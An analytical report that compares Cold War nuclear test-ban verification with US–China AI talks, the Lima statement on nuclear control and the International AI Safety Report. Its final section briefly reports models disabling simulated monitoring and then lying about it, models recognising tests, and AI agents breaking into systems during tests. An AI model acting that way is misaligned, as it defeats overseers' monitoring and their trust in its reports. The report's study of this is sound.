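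Underground tests were the hardest problem, since the tremor from a small one resembles an earthquake. The Western team wanted at least five stations to get a clear record of the ground's first movement, which helps to tell the two apart. It calculated that the world would need about 650 stations for explosions of one kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT). The Soviets proposed 100. The conference then designed a system for five kilotons, and the Soviets eventually accepted the Western figure of 160 to 170 land posts, along with about ten ships, aircraft to sample the air for radioactive debris, and inspections of suspicious sites. Between 15 and 20 of the posts would be in the Soviet Union, each with 30 or more staff. The system would still leave 20 to 100 events a year of five kilotons or more unidentified.

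Many American delegates had arrived suspecting that Moscow wanted a system it could evade, but Scoville reports that those he spoke to had changed their minds. The Soviets had pressed for a system that could detect explosions as small as one kiloton, whereas a government planning to cheat would have welcomed the Western suggestion of a less sensitive one. Moscow had also given way on inspectors and overflights, which a secretive state had good reason to resist.

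### New data, and a quarrel

The Geneva experts' conclusions about underground tests depended on a single explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada. In October 1958 the United States finished another series, Hardtack II, and five of its underground explosions produced useful seismic signals. American seismologists concluded that small explosions were considerably harder to detect and identify than the experts had thought. When American negotiators presented the data in January 1959, Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider it. They sent their scientists to a second technical meeting that November.

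Fedorov treated the 1958 report as binding and the new data as mere opinion. His colleagues objected that the American seismograph was not the instrument the experts had specified. Fisk replied that no instrument in either country met the specification. The Soviets also threw out readings from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion as unreliable, while the Americans kept them.

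These choices produced two different formulas for the relationship between an explosion's yield *Y*, its energy in kilotons, and its seismic magnitude *M*, a measure of the tremor's strength:

- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

The American and Soviet formulas give the same magnitude for an explosion of about 45 kilotons. At one kiloton, the American formula gives 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. Small earthquakes are so common that this difference greatly changed the estimate of how many were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The 1958 experts had estimated 10,000 a year, but the Americans now said 25,000 and the Soviets 3,000.

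American and Soviet scientists also quarrelled over decoupling, the theory that a tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Physicists at the RAND Corporation, where the theory originated, calculated that the signal might shrink by a factor of 300. One Soviet scientist replied that a cavity might even strengthen it. Hans Bethe defended the theory alongside Albert Latter, an opponent of a test ban, even though Bethe supported a ban and the theory weakened the case for one. Three decades later, *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, showed that the Soviets had been wrong to deny the effect but that the Americans had overestimated it. It put the reduction at a factor of up to 70 for low-frequency waves and between 7 and 10 for high-frequency ones. It also concluded that no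 one could secretly build a cavity big enough to hide more than ten kilotons.

Barth found that every scientist's position in 1959 matched his nationality. But he saw no evidence that the Soviets disbelieved their own arguments, and the Americans' instructions did not tell them to emphasise disagreement. The data were so limited that honest scientists could interpret them as their governments would have wanted. In 1963 the two governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

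### The 150-kiloton limit

On 3 July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) traces the limit to bargaining inside the American government. The director of the arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, raised the figure after learning overnight that the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of the three limits, and 150 kilotons interfered least with American weapons development.

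Both governments agreed to observe the limit from 1976, which left them almost two years to test larger warheads first. Because designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the treaty also excused one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

Each country would rely mainly on seismic waves to check the other. To find an explosion's magnitude, a seismologist measures the largest swing in the first few seconds of the P wave, the compression wave that arrives first, and corrects it for distance. The scale is logarithmic, so one extra unit means a swing ten times as large. The seismologist then averages the magnitudes from many stations and converts the result into a yield with a formula fitted to explosions of known size.

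The Americans had fitted their formula to their own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the seismic energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits the waves well, so an explosion of the same size produces a stronger signal. The Americans had already seen this effect in 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton device called Longshot on an Alaskan island and the Nevada formula put its yield at 300 kilotons.

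Suppose magnitude rises by 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, and the Soviet site adds 0.4 to the magnitude without the analyst knowing. The analyst will overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.4/0.75), or about 3.4, so a legal test of 150 kilotons will look like one of 512 kilotons.

Formulas that seismologists later published support these numbers. They give a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y* for Semipalatinsk and 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* for well-contained Nevada explosions below the water table. At 150 kilotons the results are 6.08 and 5.68, a gap of 0.40. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to the Soviet signal would estimate about 470 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment put the gap at 0.3 to 0.4, and the lower figure would give about 380 kilotons. Seismologists have continued to revise the constants. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and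 Their Uses* (2020) proposes a new formula for the Soviet site that closely fits the yields Russia announced in the early 1990s.

### The accusations

When the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force centre that monitors foreign tests began to report Soviet explosions far above it. The Carter administration protested in private, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel unanimously accepted that its estimates needed a correction for the difference between the sites. It recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to make sure it did not underestimate a Soviet test.

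Critics of the treaty thought even this was too generous. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the correction had explained away tests of about 300 kilotons, and that within a year Soviet tests again looked like twice the limit. But a half correction can produce this pattern even when nobody is cheating. The table shows what American analysts would have calculated, assuming an offset of 0.4 and a slope of 0.75.

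| True yield | No correction | Half correction | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 kilotons | 300 | 163 | 88 |
| 150 kilotons | 512 | 277 | 150 |

An 88-kiloton test would have looked like 300 kilotons before the correction and close to the 150-kiloton limit after it. If the Soviets had then tested at the limit, as the treaty allowed, the Americans would have estimated 277 kilotons. This calculation doesn't show that the Soviets did so, but it means the pattern the critics cited was not good evidence of a violation.

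From 1981 until 1990 American administrations nevertheless accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. A Pentagon witness told Congress that the estimates were uncertain by a factor of two, so a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. But with that uncertainty, a 300-kiloton test has less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and three in a row would have about one chance in 64,000. Asked in 1988 to explain the charge, the director of the arms control agency treated doubt about the measurement as evidence of guilt. He said that the government could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and added, "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating".

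But those odds apply only to random error. A wrong correction for geology shifts every reading in the same direction, and a country that knew about the error could exploit it repeatedly to cheat. Correcting it required calibration, which meant recording explosions of known yield at the Soviet site. Under the treaty, each side would hand over such data once it had ratified. The Senate did not ratify, partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately. As a result, the data that might have reassured them did not arrive until June 1988.

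Many seismologists disputed the accusations of Soviet cheating. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* used waves that travel along the ground and largely avoid the hot rock under Nevada, and in 1984 found that the seven largest Soviet tests were close to the 150-kiloton limit. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the accusations on a failure to allow properly for differences between the two countries' test sites. The Office of Technology Assessment counted about ten Soviet tests, out of more than 200, whose estimated yields were above the limit. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit, and random scatter could account for both sets. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American warheads and had little reason to clear the Soviets against the evidence, was among the first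 to conclude that they were observing the limit.

Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials exaggerated the uncertainty to prevent a complete ban on testing. Neither was neutral, since van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that wanted a ban. But they quote a former Pentagon official, Frank Gaffney, who wrote in 1988 that some in the government valued a new monitoring method for its limitations, because the more time negotiators spent on it, the easier it would be to hold off a complete ban. The doubters still had a reasonable point about calibration, since even the Office of Technology Assessment noted that many experts questioned the value of Soviet yield figures that no outsider could check.

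### Instruments at the test sites

Private American scientists gained access to the Soviet Union before their government did. On 28 May 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to put three seismic stations around each country's main test site. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the two organizations wanted to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. The first station in Kazakhstan was running by 9 July, according to Berger, Brune and colleagues in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*.

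The Soviet Union had suspended its tests in August 1985, so at first there were no nuclear explosions for the stations to record. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Moscow had not decided whether the Americans could keep recording if testing resumed. The scientists studied how well the local rock carried seismic waves, partly by setting off chemical explosions. An explosion of only ten tonnes showed up clearly 255 kilometres away. The work proved that Moscow would admit American instruments, though it fell far short of measuring a 150-kiloton weapon.

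In 1987, members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 seismic stations in the Soviet Union, and the Soviets seemed willing. The White House rejected the plan while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory.

President Reagan preferred a method called CORRTEX, which measures the explosion at the test site. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration claimed accuracy to within a factor of 1.3. Seismologists thought they could match that if they could calibrate the Soviet site. They also pointed out that CORRTEX could never detect a secret test, because it needs the host's cooperation.

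The two governments tried both methods in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's site. Several dozen Soviet scientists came to Nevada in August for the American test. Press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine put the CORRTEX readings at about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS announced an American "violation", but added that distant Soviet seismographs had measured 140 kilotons, which was within the limit. The American ambassador to the testing talks said that the yield was clearly below the limit and that neither side had a problem with it. He was probably right, because a method accurate to a factor of 1.3 can read 163 kilotons when the true yield is as low as 125. American officials had been much less forgiving of similar scatter in their estimates of Soviet tests.

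The Soviets held their half of the experiment near Semipalatinsk on 14 September, and seismologists later estimated the explosion's yield at about 112 kilotons. Americans had measured the yield on site and could now compare it with the seismic signal. A Soviet journal also published the yields of past tests, which allowed a further check. A seismic station in Norway had recorded four of those tests, and its measurements matched the published yields to within 30%. Four tests are a small sample, but the Soviet authors could not have tampered with the Norwegian recordings.

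The Senate approved the treaty with a new verification protocol in September 1990. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), the protocol combines each side's own means of observation with data exchanges, and allows seismic monitoring of any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The treaty was ratified on 11 December, seven weeks after the last Soviet test, so nobody applied the agreed procedures to another Soviet explosion.

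### How much they had agreed

The two governments took the four levels out of order. They could name the hazard by 1958, since both accepted that a test ban would need protection against secret tests. They agreed on a threshold in 1974, long before they could agree on whether either side had crossed it. They reached the figure of 150 kilotons by bargaining, and it worked as a limit even though the danger of a nuclear weapon does not jump at that yield.

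The two sides agreed on evidence last, and only in part. By 1990 both accepted a way to measure future tests, but they never issued a joint finding on the old ones. In February 1990 the American government only softened its wording, from calling violations "likely" to saying that past evidence suggested some. It also refused to publish the yields that Moscow had handed over in 1988, although a Soviet deputy foreign minister reportedly said his government had no objection.

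Both governments promised to keep their tests below the limit, and the best evidence is that they did so for 14 years without a ratified treaty. They had planned much less for how to handle an apparent violation. The United States protested and made accusations for more than a decade before the two sides measured an explosion together.

### What AI lacks

The agreement depended on a physical quantity, on measurements that either side could repeat, and on access to both test sites. The country that sets off an explosion can measure its yield to within about 10% by analysing the radioactive debris, so calibration meant sharing a figure that one side already had. AI developers have no comparable measurement of how dangerous a model is. Governments might be able to verify a limit on training compute, which is a physical quantity, but compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

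Repeatable measurement is more promising. American and Chinese testers could run the same test on the same open-weight model, each in their own country, and compare results. They would first have to agree on how long to let the model work and which tools to give it, or they would probably repeat the 1959 quarrel over seismographs. Their results would also go out of date, because a new AI model can behave differently from the last. The rock under Kazakhstan stayed the same from one nuclear test to the next, so one good calibration was useful for years.

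Access is the condition most clearly missing for AI. Americans can download and examine most Chinese models, but the leading American models are closed, and neither government has let the other's inspectors into its laboratories. Washington and Moscow opened their test sites when they had fairly little left to hide about explosions of that size. Both had presumably tested their big warheads before the limit took effect, and more accurate missiles had since made high yields less important. Washington and Beijing are still competing over the capabilities an inspector would want to examine.

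## The 2024 Geneva talks and the statement on nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their governments' first talks on AI. The talks lasted one day and produced no joint text. By comparison, the scientists who met there in 1958 argued over seismic data for seven weeks. Six months after the 2024 talks, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on a sentence about nuclear weapons. The official AI talks then lapsed until 2026.

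### From Woodside to Geneva

The talks grew out of Biden's meeting with Xi at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. The two governments published little about what the leaders had agreed on AI. On 13 May 2024 the White House wrote that both leaders had noted the need to address the risks of advanced systems. Two days later, in its *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), it wrote that they had affirmed the need to bring government experts together. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the Chinese foreign ministry spoke of carrying out a "consensus" from San Francisco.

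American officials previewed the meeting in a call with reporters on condition of anonymity, according to the Associated Press' *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence* (2024). *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* (Han, 2024) reported that the two sides would discuss how each defined "risk" and "safety", and that nobody expected a joint statement. One official quoted in Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* said the talks would focus on advanced systems and that the results would influence later rounds.

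Xinhua reported that the agreed agenda covered the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", a category that allowed either side to raise almost anything.

Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology, led the American delegation, which also included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. It included officials from the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, the Cyberspace Administration (the internet regulator), the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency), and the technology and industry ministries. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry, although American officials had told reporters that they would raise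 the Chinese military's growing interest in AI.

### Two accounts of one day

Each government published its own summary on 15 May. Watson, the National Security Council's spokesperson, called the discussion "candid and constructive". She wrote that the United States had stressed the need for safe, secure and trustworthy AI and raised concerns about its misuse, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). She also wanted to keep lines of communication open.

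The Chinese summary called the exchange "in-depth, professional and constructive". *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the English version from the state broadcaster CGTN, reports that China supports global rules on AI with the United Nations as the main channel, and objects to American "restrictions and repression" of its AI industry. Translators differed on how angry the objection was. CGTN called China's position "solemn", while the newsletter Geopolitechs called it "stern".

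The White House statement omitted China's protest about technology restrictions, and the Chinese summary omitted the American accusation that China had misused AI. Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, compared the two and pointed out that Watson did not explain what kind of misuse she meant. She could have meant military use, which the officials had mentioned beforehand, or domestic surveillance or political disinformation, both of which Keaten and Chan discuss as background.

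The Chinese complaint, about American restrictions on technology, is easier to identify. The Commerce Department had restricted sales of advanced chips, and in August 2023 Biden had ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI. A few days before the meeting, Reuters reported that his administration was also considering controls on the most advanced AI models. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) cited that report as evidence of American intentions.

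Later accounts tend to reduce the meeting to an argument in which the Americans talked about misuse and the Chinese about restrictions. The official texts confirm that each side made its complaint, but they give each complaint a single sentence and don't show how much of the day it took up. *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a May 2026 essay from Geopolitechs, says the Americans "focused heavily" on misuse but gives no source for "heavily".

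### The missing specialists

According to the same essay, some Americans complained privately that the Chinese delegation consisted mostly of diplomats and general policy officials, and that the discussion never seriously engaged with the risks of frontier models. The essay attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the talks.

The published lists name agencies rather than people, so they don't show whether technical experts attended. The Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Science and Technology might have sent engineers or international liaison staff. The American delegation was also led by a national security official and a diplomat, and the White House did not say it had brought anyone whose job was testing models.

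If the complaint is accurate, Beijing may have had a sensible reason for its choice. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, argued in July 2026 that talks let Washington see China's successes, failures and vulnerabilities. She asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand those vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). A Chinese official who suspected that Americans thought this way would hesitate to send a laboratory scientist to the talks. But without such scientists, neither side could test the other's technical claims.

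Ryan Hass, a former official who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, called the meeting "shambolic" and diplomatically unprepared in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He said that the two sides had arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the results, but he did not say that he had been present. Both governments' announced agendas included technical risks, so the mismatch he describes was probably over what each side hoped to get from the meeting.

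Chinese commentators were more positive about the meeting but more critical of Washington. Li Haidong of the China Foreign Affairs University told Global Times that the United States tended to weaponise AI to hold back China's development. Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences thought American officials' remarks before the talks showed that the hardliners would not change. Neither described the talks themselves. In the state-run China Daily, Xu and Yang (2024, *Talks open window for cooperation*) reported that experts hoped the two countries would learn from each other's experience of governing AI. Two years later, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University still regarded Geneva as a "cautious but meaningful step" (Sun, 2026, *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*). A more sceptical essay in Project Syndicate argued that both governments wanted the world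 to see them talking but had little real commitment to dialogue.

The Geneva talks barely met the first of this report's four tests. According to the Chinese summary, both sides recognised that AI brings risks as well as opportunities, which is too general to count as naming a hazard. The only specific danger either government named was misuse, and the American wording included China among those responsible. Rivals have the least reason to cooperate on this class of hazard. Neither summary contains any shared evidence, threshold or promise of action. The organisers had not set out to produce any, but they had hoped to compare definitions of "risk" and "safety", and neither summary shows that the two sides did so.

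### One sentence in Lima

The day before the Geneva talks began, Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024) reported that the United States was urging China to join a declaration on AI and nuclear arms. The official who briefed Radio Free Asia would not comment on the chances of such a pledge. In September, delegates to a summit on military AI in Seoul adopted a non-binding agreement to keep nuclear weapons under human control, but China did not join it, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024).

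Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November, and both governments' accounts of the meeting included the principle. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before. When reporters asked what had changed since Seoul, he replied that he couldn't speak for Chinese decision-making, according to the White House transcript, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Pressed about the negotiation, he said only that there had been no agreement at Woodside and now there was one.

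The American account of the meeting is the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Xinhua reporters Han and Yang wrote the Chinese account, and China's Ministry of Commerce republished an English version, *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024).

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both leaders affirmed the need | Both leaders affirmed the need |
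| International cooperation, and AI for the good of all | Both leaders affirmed the need | Both leaders affirmed the need |
| Addressing the risks of AI systems and improving AI safety | Both leaders affirmed the need | Absent |
| Developing military AI prudently and responsibly | Both leaders stressed the need | Absent |

Xi may have agreed to the last two points in conversation, but his government chose not to tell its own public. Its omission of military AI suggests one reason China refused in Seoul but accepted in Lima. The Seoul summit dealt with military AI in general, while in Lima Beijing could publish the nuclear principle without the rest. Chinese diplomats may also have been saving the concession for a meeting between the leaders, where it would earn more credit.

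In the White House readout and the English version of the Chinese text, the nuclear sentence does not mention AI, so readers have to infer the link from the surrounding sentences. The link is plainer in the Chinese original, where the nuclear clause ends a long sentence about AI. Xinhua made it explicit in a short English item, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), by adding "instead of AI". Some press reports also overstated the sentence. Nover (2024), in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, wrote that the two powers had agreed that humans would make any decision to deploy nuclear weapons, although the leaders had only affirmed the need for human control and had not promised it.

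### Why this was easier

The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which neither country was planning to hand to a machine. Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of it. The United States had already committed in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keeping a human involved in nuclear decisions. China's leaders, who insist on the Party's absolute command of the armed forces, have their own reasons not to delegate the decision. So neither side had to cancel a programme. A broader statement on military AI would have been more awkward for the Chinese army, which hopes to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies.

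The statement also did not require either side to reveal anything, as talks on cyberattack might. Biden and Xi could endorse human control without disclosing how their warning systems or launch procedures worked.

The agreement was easy partly because it left out the hard cases. Suppose an AI system interprets satellite and radar data as showing incoming missiles and recommends immediate retaliation, and a president has six minutes to accept or refuse. A person makes the decision, so the government could claim to have respected the statement. But the AI system determines what the president sees, and the president has no time to check it. The Lima statement does not define control or mention early warning, target selection or conventional weapons that might strike nuclear forces by mistake.

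### A promise nobody can inspect

One objection to the statement is that neither government can tell whether the other is keeping its word. Seismic waves from Soviet nuclear tests could be detected as far away as Norway, but a change in launch software produces no signal that another country could detect. An inspector would have to examine some of a state's most secret computer systems, and the operators could alter them the day after the inspector left.

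Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, cites a 2015 agreement between the United States and China as a discouraging precedent for such promises. The two countries agreed not to conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, since neither side trusted the other to judge "intent". The comparison with the Lima statement is only partly fair. Stealing designs is profitable, so both governments had a standing reason to break the 2015 pledge. Automating a nuclear launch offers much less, but a government might still do it to ensure retaliation if a surprise attack killed its leaders, and it would have strong reason to keep that secret.

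The statement is also cheap talk in Crawford and Sobel's sense, because a state that secretly planned to automate its arsenal could have made it just as easily. China's absence from the Seoul agreement suggests that Beijing thought at least some declarations of this kind had consequences, but this is weak evidence because much else was in dispute there.

A norm that nobody can verify may still be useful. An American or Chinese officer who opposes an automated launch system can now point out that their head of state has publicly rejected the idea. If a defector or a leaked document exposed such a system, the government responsible would have to explain why it had contradicted its own leader. Negotiators also have a text to build on, and the 2026 understanding on human involvement in major military decisions extends the same principle. Sullivan defended the statement as a place to start. He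 said the larger danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in either field.

People who have negotiated with China seem to share his view of where to begin. Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six people from unofficial dialogues or AI safety work to rate twelve possible topics for talks. The former officials saw a better than even chance of meaningful progress on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The sample is very small, and many of the thirteen people were Kimmel's own contacts. They also knew from the Lima statement that agreement on nuclear risk was possible, which may have raised their ratings.

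The statement passes the first test because both governments named the same hazard. It fails the second because they exchanged no evidence about how an automated system might go wrong. In May 2026, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) was still urging the two leaders to share their perceptions of the nuclear escalation risks that AI creates. The statement partly meets the third test, since human control is a threshold of a kind, but the governments have not agreed on what would count as losing it. The fourth test requires a commitment to act. The leaders came closest to one by implying that each country would restrain itself, but they did not settle what either would do if it suspected the other of crossing that threshold. VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024) noted at the time that it was unclear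 whether further talks or action would follow.

### Two years without a second round

American officials and Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024) both described the Geneva talks as the first in a series. But the two governments did not agree on another round until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and Xiao confirms that they held no formal AI dialogue in the two years between.

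Trump's return to office only partly explains the lack of a second round, since Biden remained president for eight months after Geneva and his officials didn't hold one either. Within a week of the Geneva meeting, RSIS (2024), a Singaporean research school, warned that a new Trump administration might suspend the talks. In Lima, Sullivan admitted he had no assurance that his successors would carry anything forward. According to Geopolitechs, the new White House was unenthusiastic about the dialogue, and its dealings with Beijing on AI centred on chip exports and access to computing power.

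American disappointment with the first meeting may explain those months, though the evidence comes from the same unnamed people who complained about the Chinese delegation. Geopolitechs adds that the United States later gathered a network of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China. The approaching election must also have made a long negotiation less attractive to both sides. Neither government publicly called the talks off. In Lima both still praised them as candid and constructive, and each noted that it had co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the United Nations. The AI talks seem to have faded away, unlike several of the failed US–China dialogues Kimmel cites, which Beijing suspended in anger. For example, it halted military and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022.

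Some Chinese observers think the American silence is strategic. As Geopolitechs summarises their view, Washington proposes guardrails when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when it is large. The timing fits this theory poorly. The Geopolitechs essay cites Stanford University's finding that American and Chinese models had repeatedly traded places at the top since 2025, yet official talks stayed frozen for more than a year after that began.

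A better explanation for the restart is that a specific danger alarmed both governments. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group of users. On 24 April a US Treasury official said that AI safety and threats from non-state actors would be on the agenda for the Beijing summit. China's foreign ministry offered no information when asked on 7 May who would lead the Chinese side. The leaders agreed to the new round a week later, but in July Chow still found few details of what it would cover.

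## Joint scientific assessments: Bletchley, the International AI Safety Report and expert dialogues

American and Chinese scientists kept meeting and writing about AI risk together while the official talks lapsed between 2024 and 2026. Some of this work followed from a declaration both governments endorsed at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The scientists have since agreed on much more than the diplomats did in Geneva, but their governments have accepted only part of what the scientists agreed on.

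### What governments endorsed at Bletchley

The United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They expected such harm to come from intentional misuse or "unintended issues of control", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

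The Bletchley Declaration was more specific than anything the two governments published after the Geneva talks six months later. It covers misuse and loss of control but does not mention military AI or one state using AI against another. Including either subject would probably have made it much harder for Washington and Beijing to endorse the same text.

Governments committed themselves to little by endorsing the declaration, which is not a treaty and whose promises are heavily qualified. They resolved to identify risks of shared concern, build a common scientific understanding of them, and develop their own policies, while recognising that these might differ with national circumstances and laws. They did not set a level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous, and none of them promised to delay or stop any model.

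On the second day a smaller group discussed testing new models. The British chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), lists the United States, nine other countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China had helped to name the hazards but was not part of this discussion of how to measure them. The list doesn't show whether China declined or was not invited.

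### How the International AI Safety Report is made

At the summit the British government announced a joint scientific report and commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead it. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), an interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The second followed in February 2026. The UK government (2025) agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries chose a long-term international home for it.

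The UK government's rules for the first edition, published as *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), let the chair, Bengio, choose the writers, set the scope and decide the final wording. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), outside specialists comment on early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel. The participating governments and several international organisations nominate the panel's members. Under the 2024 rules, Bengio and the secretariat try to bring the panel to a consensus. If they fail, he decides, and a panel member who still disagrees can have that view recorded in a footnote or appendix. The writers must state where experts disagree and may not recommend policies.

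Nominees can change the text. Ciarán Seoighe, who represented Ireland, said in Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* that his country had objected to how early drafts treated human rights and that the team in Britain dealt with this in later versions. But no government has to approve the AI report, so a sentence's inclusion does not show that any government has accepted it. In contrast, member governments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change approve the summary of each report line by line, so a government that lets a sentence through has in some sense accepted it.

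Americans have a much larger part in the writing than Chinese scientists do. The 2026 edition names 33 writers besides Bengio. About a third work at American institutions, and one, Kwan Yee Ng, works for a Chinese organisation, Beijing-based Concordia AI. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University are among the senior advisers. The industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no major Chinese developer.

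### What the 2026 edition found

Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups already use AI in cyberattacks. In a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. AI was less reliable in long, multi-stage attacks, where it lost track of its progress or failed to recover from simple errors. Bengio and colleagues could not determine whether AI would help attackers more than defenders, or whether it had made attacks more frequent, since better detection might explain some of the observed increase.

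The International AI Safety Report also said that nobody had reported an attack that AI carried out entirely by itself. Its evidence cut-off was December 2025, and by the summer of 2026 agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

The International AI Safety Report describes one politically awkward case without naming the company or the attacker. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models for 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion. The developer was Anthropic, which blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Omitting the names may have made the text easier for a panel with a Chinese member to accept. It also meant that the joint assessment avoided deliberate use of AI by the rival state, the hazard on which the two governments are most divided.

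The evidence on biological misuse was more open to interpretation. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon. But good answers to laboratory questions do not show that a novice could produce a pathogen. To measure how much AI helps, researchers run uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Early studies were small and found little or no effect, while a more recent one found substantial help. All of these studies are indirect. They use harmless tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, because using real weapons procedures could break the law or a treaty.

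Some experts argue that novices still face serious obstacles to getting equipment and regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures. Experts also disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or makes skilled people more efficient. The answer affects which precautions make sense, because a filter that stops a novice may barely slow a trained microbiologist.

Experts disagreed most about loss of control. Some think it could end in human extinction. Others find that implausible because they expect AI will never become capable enough or monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The International AI Safety Report organised the dispute around three conditions. An AI system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. The report concluded that current systems lacked the necessary abilities but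 showed early signs of them. In one laboratory experiment, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated monitoring and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Models had also become better at recognising when they were being tested, so developers might miss a dangerous ability until after release.

The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control strictly, as a situation in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computer systems and its American operators shut it down the next day, the incident would not qualify. Officials in Beijing and Washington could both accept the report's account of loss of control and still disagree about whether such a break-in was an example or an ordinary security failure.

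### Which government backed it

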